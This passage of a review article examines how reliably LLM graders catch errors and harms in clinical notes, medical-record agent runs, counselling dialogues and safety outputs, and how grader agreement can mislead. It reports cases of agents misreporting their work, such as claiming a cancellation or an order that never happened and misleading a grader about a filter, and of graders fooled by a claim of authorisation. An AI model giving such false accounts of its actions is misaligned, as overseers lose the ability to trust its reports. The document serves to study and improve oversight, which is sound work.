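| Three-step system | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| GEPA's prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Every grader's detection rate rose, but so did its rate of flagging supposedly clean notes. Some of those flags may be correct, because real notes have more gaps. The three-step system marked an average of 2.0 facts as missing per real note, up from 1.1.

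GEPA's prompt gave a perfect score of 10 to between 90% and 94% of the clean constructed notes, but to only 56% of the real notes without known errors. The rate of apparent false alarms ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribe products, so a hospital would need to set a separate threshold for each one.

A lower threshold on the real notes, flagging scores below 8, brought detection to 32.2% and apparent false alarms to 5.2%. Fox and colleagues chose that threshold using the same notes, so it might do worse on new ones. The three-step system, which they didn't recalibrate, flagged 45 notes with a verified omission. In 34 of them, the flag appeared to name the same missing fact as the panel, judging by the overlap in wording.

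### What a grader needs to see of an agent's work

When a clinical note omits something, the evidence is in the transcript. When an agent takes actions, the evidence may instead be in an order it placed, a reply from the record system or a step it never took. Ghafouri varied how much of this evidence the graders could see.

The simulated hospital record system was MedAgentBench, which has tasks written by physicians. Ghafouri planted the 416 faults in copies of 193 correct runs. AI agents produced 137 of those runs, and the other 56 were scripted. The 60 harmless edits made little difference to the results. The table gives the average results of the six open-weight graders when they were told to check each step.

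| What the graders saw | Δ, final answer unchanged by the fault | Δ, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Agent's actions as well | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Record system's replies as well | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Agent's reasoning as well | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When the graders saw only the final answer, they could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. When asked for an overall assessment instead of a check of each step, they flagged 56% of the correct runs. When they saw the full record, Δ for all faults together was 0.75 and false alarms fell to 6%.

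Graders that saw only the answer had a Δ of zero, even for faults that changed the answer. A wrong potassium value can look as plausible as the right one, so a grader can detect the change only if it can compare the two. Showing graders the record system's replies to the agent's actions raised Δ by 0.64 for values that the agent had misreported.

The agent's reasoning did not help graders overall, and it lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18. One possible reason is that graders believe the agent's account. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a test of graders for web-browsing agents, describes a case in which an agent misled the grader. The grader wrote that the agent had successfully applied a filter, then wrongly judged the run a success.

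Graders sometimes identify a contradiction but still rate the output "safe", as in nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed. Requiring graders to flag every contradiction they identify might recover some of these cases, much as the rule about critical facts did for clinical notes, but Ghafouri didn't test such a rule.

The graders' instructions mattered less than the evidence they saw. When graders saw the same material, different instructions changed Δ by at most 0.10. Instructions mattered more in Mohammadi's customer-support test. For faults that left the reply unchanged, a grader that saw every step had a Δ of 1.00 when told to check each step, but 0.69 when told to judge only the reply.

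Seeing every step also didn't ensure that Mohammadi's grader checked the reply. In one run, the agent ended by saying it had cancelled a subscription, though nothing in the record mentioned one. The grader went through all six steps, concluded the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with 92% confidence. The test included four invented promises. The grader caught one of them all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

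### Severity and type of error

Ghafouri's graders caught the most severe faults more often than the rest, with a Δ 0.16 higher. But only 12 faults were at the top severity level, and nine of those were tenfold overdoses, so the higher Δ may just mean that graders are good at spotting wrong doses, regardless of how harmful they are.

The results for each type of fault support this reading. The table shows how often an average grader and a majority of the six caught each type when given the full record. It also includes two automatic checks: a set of rules that Ghafouri wrote and the benchmark's own scoring program.

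| Type of fault | Cases | Average grader | Majority of graders | Ghafouri's rules | Benchmark's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 78% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
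| Value misreported | 60 | 49% | 35% | 70% | 100% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 80% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| **All faults** | **416** | **84%** | **87%** | **71%** | **91%** |

With the full record, the graders caught about 94% of the most severe faults and 84% of the others. More than half of this gap comes from misreported values, which were by far the hardest faults to detect and none of which was at the top level of harm. Excluding them raises the detection rate for the less severe faults to about 91%.

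Comparing tenfold overdoses with tenfold underdoses, which are less severe, holds the fault type constant. The six graders made 54 judgements of overdoses and caught the error in 93% of them. MedGemma 27B made all four misses. The rate for all dose errors was also 93%, so the graders caught underdoses about as often. Greater potential harm did not appear to make a dose error easier to detect, although a modest difference could easily be missed with only nine cases of each kind.

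The majority also missed 18 faults in the top two levels of potential harm, all of them misreported values.

### Combining graders with fixed rules

The benchmark's program accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check, because it tests whether the agent placed the right order, and the agent had done so in each run. The program needs the correct answers in advance, so it wouldn't be available for new patients.

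Ghafouri's rules don't need those answers. They check, for instance, that the agent looked up the relevant laboratory result before placing an order, and they caught every skipped check. Flagging a run if either the rules or a majority of graders objected caught 97% of all faults, because the two methods have different weaknesses. For example, the rules missed every wrong code, but the majority caught them all. For every fault type except misreported values, one of the two methods caught all the cases, so the dozen or so missed faults must all have been misreported values.

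Adding more graders helped much less. Combining all six raised Δ only from 0.81, for the best single grader, to about 0.85, because the graders tended to miss the same faults.

The 97% figure comes without a false-alarm rate. The correct runs couldn't be used to measure one, because Ghafouri counted a run as correct only if it passed the rules. The rules may also suit this test unusually well, since the same researcher wrote both the rules and the faults.

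Agents sometimes skip checks in unmodified runs too. The rules flagged nine of the 587 such runs that the benchmark's program accepted. In each of the nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify that decision.

### Inspecting the result instead of the record

A complete record of an agent's actions may not show the harm they caused. An agent might email a presentation to a staff mailing list, as its user asked, without anyone noticing that the list includes an outside address. The record would look normal, and a grader would have to check the addresses on the list to find the leak.

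In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) use this example to introduce a test outside medicine. They kept the grading model and the definitions of harm fixed and changed only the evidence available to the grader. One version of the grader read the record of the agent's actions and its final message. Another saw neither, but could inspect the files, settings and other data the agent left behind. The agents worked in three simulated computer environments, where the harms included stealing data and destroying files.

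Both versions of the grader gave a verdict on 127 confirmed harms. The version that read the record caught 60% of them, the version that inspected the result caught 78%, and together they caught 86%. The version that inspected the result missed harms that left no lasting trace, and in one case it couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed.

The extra coverage came with more false alarms. In the one environment with human-labelled harmless runs, the version that read the record flagged 6 of 86 and the inspecting version flagged 14. Flagging a run if either version objected would produce 14 to 20 false alarms, or 16% to 23% of those runs. The harms also aren't graded by severity, so we can't tell from the study whether inspection finds the worst ones.

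Setia and colleagues also tested whether an agent's task description could mislead the grader. They kept the agent's harmful command the same but told the agent that it had authorisation. The version of the grader that read the record caught four of six harmful runs without this change and one of six with it. The inspecting version caught all six in both conditions. With so few runs, the drop could be due to chance.

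Giving one grader both kinds of evidence worked less well than running two graders. In the environment with human labels, the combined grader made about half as many checks per run as the grader that could only inspect the result (12.6 compared with 24.1), and it missed more of the harm.

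## Agreement with human experts

In an agreement study, a grader and human experts judge the same outputs separately, and the tester measures how often their verdicts match. The study can use real model outputs, which avoids the worry that planted errors are too easy to find. But the tester then can't control which errors appear, and severe ones may be very rare.

Suppose doctors review 1,000 chatbot answers and find nothing wrong with 890, minor errors in 100 and dangerous errors in 10. A grader flags all 100 minor errors and passes the rest, including every dangerous one. Its verdicts match the doctors' on 99% of the answers. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't reveal that the grader missed the dangerous errors, because κ is still 0.95. On Landis and Koch's scale, which researchers often use to interpret κ, anything above 0.8 is "almost perfect" agreement.

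Real graders are unlikely to fail in such a clear-cut way, but Ghafouri's test of MedGemma 27B showed that a grader can have good overall figures and still miss overdoses. An agreement figure is an average over the sample, so it mostly reflects the common cases.

### Counselling dialogues

In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's grades with experts' judgements of conversations between simulated clients and chatbots acting as mental health counsellors. GPT-4o-mini scored the harm in each conversation from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (severe harm). Two experts judged 100 of the conversations without seeing the scores, but they answered only whether each one was harmful. For the comparison, the team counted any score of 2 or more as "harmful" and dropped conversations on which an expert was neutral.

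The counts in the last two columns follow from Lee and colleagues' published percentages. In the last row, "harmful" means both experts said so.

| Compared with | Dialogues | Raw agreement | κ | Harmful dialogues flagged | Other dialogues flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 91 | 86.8% | 0.33 | 75 of 82 | 5 of 9 |
| Expert B | 90 | 80.0% | 0.39 | 63 of 67 | 14 of 23 |
| Both experts | 86 | 77.9% | 0.34 | 59 of 62 | 16 of 24 |

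Lee and colleagues describe this as strong alignment and conclude that the severity rubric captures clinically meaningful distinctions. The grader did flag 91% to 95% of the dialogues that experts called harmful, and in counselling, missing a harmful dialogue is probably worse than flagging a harmless one.

However, a grader that called every dialogue harmful would have matched expert A 90% of the time, more often than GPT-4o-mini did, and expert B 74% of the time, less often than GPT-4o-mini did. The experts considered most of the dialogues harmful, so raw agreement was bound to be high. κ is low because GPT-4o-mini flagged as harmful more than half of the few dialogues that an expert considered harmless. All three κ values are only "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale.

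The comparison also can't show whether the five levels are in the right order. Because every score from 2 to 5 counts as "harmful", a grader that gave the most damaging replies a 2 and the mildest harmful ones a 5 would get the same results.

Lee and colleagues discuss examples at levels 2, 3 and 4, and report that experts judged the level 4 examples the worst. These are only illustrations, however, and some are debatable. In a level 2 example, a client says that overdosing isn't really dangerous, and the counsellor asks what makes them feel that way without correcting them. In a level 4 example, a client would rather take herbal supplements than prescribed antidepressants, and the counsellor replies that some people do prefer that. The experts worried that this client might take the reply as approval to stop their medication. Another clinician could reasonably rate the overdose example as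 worse, since a client who believes that overdoses are harmless could die from one.

### Medical answers and clinical summaries

*LLMs as Medical Safety Judges* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2025) compared graders with experts on judging harm and text quality. Four small models each answered 270 health questions from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention website, giving 1,080 answers. Three annotators with medical or public health training rated each answer on eight criteria, and the study treated their median rating as correct. Five open-weight models then graded the answers without a reference answer.

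The last column of the table gives the share of answers that the experts put in the least serious group for each criterion.

| Criterion | Average accuracy of graders | Range | Expert labels in the least serious group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 99% | 99% | 99.8% |
| Agreement with scientific consensus | 98% | 95–99% | 95.3% |
| Bias | 97% | 92–98% | 100% |
| Inappropriate or incorrect content | 95% | 93–97% | 79.0% |
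| Likelihood of harm | 79% | 57–93% | 100% |
| Extent of harm | 70% | 41–91% | 99.2% |
| Missing content | 68% | 13–89% | 85.9% |
| Empathy | 49% | 30–61% | 96.4% |

The graders matched the experts much better on grammar than on harm. None of the 1,080 answers had a median rating of "death or severe harm", and only about nine were in the middle group, so the study can't show whether these graders would recognise a life-threatening answer. Diekmann and colleagues acknowledge that the lopsided labels limit what they can conclude about critical safety problems.

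The low accuracy on extent of harm seems to come mostly from false alarms. If the least serious group means "no harm", as the grading scale suggests, a grader could have underestimated the harm in at most 0.8% of the answers, and always answering "no harm" would have been more accurate than all five graders. The results for incorrect content are more encouraging. The graders averaged 95% accuracy, while always choosing the most common label would have been right 79% of the time.

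These comparisons are tentative because two of the five graders, Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, have identical accuracies on all eight criteria. That could be a mistake in the table, or both models may have given the same default answer almost every time.

A second test gives some evidence that the graders weren't approving everything. Diekmann and colleagues had ChatGPT write 35 plausible answers that contradicted the scientific consensus, such as recommending antibiotics for a parasitic infection. The graders failed on only one, the claim that Kyasanur Forest disease, a viral illness, spreads through unpasteurised milk. Other infections do spread that way, so the error is easy to believe. This is a good result for old open-weight models working without a reference answer. However, the test covered only whether statements were false, and the annotators didn't rate how much harm the 35 answers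 could do.

Li and colleagues reviewed 134 healthcare studies and found that, in those that compared graders with experts, alignment was often moderate to strong, although reliability varied substantially between tasks. The studies used different measures of alignment, such as percentage agreement, κ and correlation, so a "strong" result in one may not mean the same as in another. For example, a grader's scores can correlate strongly with experts' scores even if the grader is consistently stricter or more lenient.

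One favourable result concerns AI-written clinical summaries. *LLM Judges Align with Clinicians on Clinical Summaries*, a trade report on a 2025 study by Croxford and colleagues, suggests that a grader with a rubric could help hospitals decide which summaries experts should review first. That seems sensible, because experts would still see the summaries. Letting the grader approve summaries by itself because it agreed with clinicians would be riskier, unless the study included enough dangerous errors to show that the grader catches them. The MedJUDGE review found that researchers seldom check this.

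### Harmful content

Agreement can also depend on which model wrote the outputs being graded. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues had several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decide whether French medical answers meant the same as a reference answer. They found that the verdicts were sensitive to which model had written the answer. A grader validated on one chatbot's outputs may therefore need checking again before it is used on another's.

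*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared human labels with the verdicts of four models trained as safety graders: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench grader, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. Four open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters wrote the graded outputs in reply to 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The requests were either in plain form or used one of four jailbreak techniques.

The study has 6,642 human labels. The research team provided 2,370, and paid annotators who had passed a ten-question quiz provided the other 4,272. The team reviewed 90 of the paid assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether an output was harmful. The labels are careful, but most don't come from specialists in weapons, crime or disinformation.

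Half of the outputs in the main test were harmful by design, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The four graders averaged 57% according to the paper's text, but 53% according to a figure caption. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench grader was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The graders were generally slightly less accurate on smaller models' outputs.

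Changing the flagging threshold didn't solve the problem. For outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on how the request was made, where 0.5 is chance.

These figures look much worse than most earlier results partly because of how the team chose the outputs. People labelled only outputs that another grader had already scored as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals that any grader gets right. The four graders were therefore judging mostly difficult cases, so 57% isn't an estimate of their accuracy on everything a model writes. The study also didn't cover harmful outputs that the first grader passed.

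Researchers normally measure how often a model gives harmful answers by counting the flagged ones, so the selected outputs still matter. People confirmed only 1,437 of the 6,642 flags, or 22%. A different mix of models and requests would give a different percentage, but a safety score based on unchecked flags could be far off. The paper recommends correcting the score for the share of flags that are right, and collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

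*A Coin Flip for Safety* also offers ReliableBench, a subset of the 41 requests, out of 100, that the graders judged most accurately. Average accuracy rises to 70% on this subset, partly because keeping the items with the highest accuracy always raises the average. The subset is useful for comparing models with less noise, but a developer who tests only on it won't learn how a model handles requests that are harder to grade.

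The human labels run from 1 to 5 and measure how fully the model complied with the request, from outright refusal to full compliance without reservations, not how severe the harm would be. Instructions that would never work could still count as harmful if the response was clearly an attempt to help. A grader that matched these labels perfectly would therefore be good at recognising compliance but might still be unable to tell a useless answer from a dangerous one.

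The four graders are also old, and the study included no large general-purpose model as a grader. Its results are a reason to check current graders on difficult outputs, but they can't be used to estimate how well those graders would do.

### Disagreement between graders

Human labels are expensive, so researchers sometimes compare graders with one another instead. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3 27B, Command A and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model graded GPT-4o-mini's answers to 356 requests. Of these, 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as whom to hire, and 56 involved violence and other overt harms.

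The table gives the results for English. Krippendorff's alpha (α) corrects for chance as κ does but can handle more than two raters.

| Question about the answer | Regulated advice: agreement | Regulated advice: α | Overt harm: agreement | Overt harm: α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Does it refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Is it helpful? | 90% | 0.19 | 90% | 0.78 |
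| Does it give warnings? | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77% | 0.54 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85% | 0.19 | 54% | 0.03 |

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that six LLM graders agreed no more than chance on whether regulated advice was safe. They conclude that models are unreliable at identifying safety problems in this kind of advice and better at identifying overt harm. Their study has no human labels, so it can show that the graders are inconsistent but not which of them are wrong.

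One grader may account for most of the disagreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the regulated advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it, while the other graders passed most of it. If five graders passed every answer and a sixth flagged three-quarters of them, pairs of graders would agree 75% of the time on average and α would be below zero, much as in the table. That disagreement is about policy, and a clearer definition of "unsafe" might remove it without making any of the graders better at spotting bad advice.

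The two groups of answers also differed in how hard they were to grade. GPT-4o-mini mostly refused the requests about overt harm or gave standard disclaimers, and refusals are easy to recognise, but its regulated advice took many forms. The higher agreement on overt harm may be due as much to the refusals as to the subject.

Still, the study found some inconsistency that a difference in policy can't explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated one answer safe in English but unsafe in a Hindi translation. The reason it gave for the unsafe rating was the lack of warnings, but the English version had no warnings either.

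Lee and colleagues found even lower agreement on counselling. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite re-grade the chatbots' counselling replies to check whether GPT-4o-mini, the original grader, favoured chatbots from its own developer. They found no sign that it did, but the two graders gave the same verdict on only 41% to 62% of replies, depending on the chatbot. They attribute this to real differences between the chatbots.

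Such differences might explain why agreement varied, but not why two graders so often reached opposite verdicts on the same reply. Assuming each reply had a right verdict, one grader was wrong whenever they disagreed. At 41% agreement, their average accuracy can't have been above about 70%, even if they were right every time they agreed. The choice of grader could therefore greatly affect how harmful a chatbot appears.

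### Why agreement between graders can mislead

High agreement between graders would be reassuring if they made their mistakes independently. For two graders with the same accuracy and yes/no verdicts:

Agreement = 2 × accuracy − 1 + 2 × share of cases that both get wrong

Among equally accurate pairs of graders, those that agree more often also share more errors. For example, if two graders are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree in 68% of cases and are both wrong in 4%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree in all cases and are both wrong in 20%.

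A panel of graders also improves accuracy less when its members make the same errors. If three graders are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time with independent errors, but only 80% of the time with identical errors.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested whether safety graders make errors independently by measuring each of four graders' accuracy on outputs that the other three had misjudged. If errors were independent, each grader's accuracy on these outputs should have been about the same as usual. For three of the four graders, it instead fell from between 51% and 59% overall to between 17% and 30%. For some requests, the graders were nearly unanimous and usually wrong.

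The team collected 971 of these cases, in which at most one grader was right, into a test set called JudgeStressTest. A developer could use it to look for a grader whose mistakes differ from those of the graders already in use. Such a grader would add more to a panel than another that agrees with them.

The graders may make the same errors because they react to the same surface features, as most graders did to apologies in the tests by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant. Some outputs are also harder to judge, and several graders will misjudge a difficult output even if they have nothing else in common. In both cases, their agreement is poor evidence that the verdict is right.

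### How an agreement study could test severity

An agreement study needs enough severe errors to test how reliably a grader catches them. A grader that misses 5% of severe errors would probably catch every one in a small sample of them. A tester needs 59 severe errors to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. If one output in 100 contains such an error, experts would have to review about 5,900 randomly chosen outputs to find that many.

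A cheaper approach is to collect severe cases deliberately, from incident reports, planted errors and outputs flagged by other tools, and add a smaller random sample. The grader under test shouldn't choose the cases, because experts would never see the errors it passes. The tester must also report the deliberate and random samples separately, or weight them by how common each kind of output is. Otherwise, severe errors would seem much more common than they are.

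The experts then need to rate severity on a scale, without seeing the grader's scores. Several should rate each output so that the study can report how well they agree on severity itself, because experts may agree more on some qualities than on others. In *LongQAEval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), physicians assessed answers to 300 real patient questions, and their agreement differed between correctness, relevance and safety. The experts should also give their own overall verdict, because physicians who only apply the grader's rubric, as in HealthBench's check, won't record errors that the rubric leaves out.

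The results should show the grader's scores at each expert-assigned severity level, starting with the share of the most severe errors that the grader passed. The tester can then take pairs of outputs that the experts placed at different levels and count how often the grader gave the more dangerous one the worse score. If the sample includes harmless rewordings, the same count shows whether the grader penalises them more than real errors.

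Lee and colleagues could run a first version with material they already have. Their 100 dialogues include scores from 1 to 5, so the experts would only need to rate them again on the same scale. Some levels might contain only a handful of dialogues, but the results would still give a first measurement of whether experts and the grader rank the harms in the same order.
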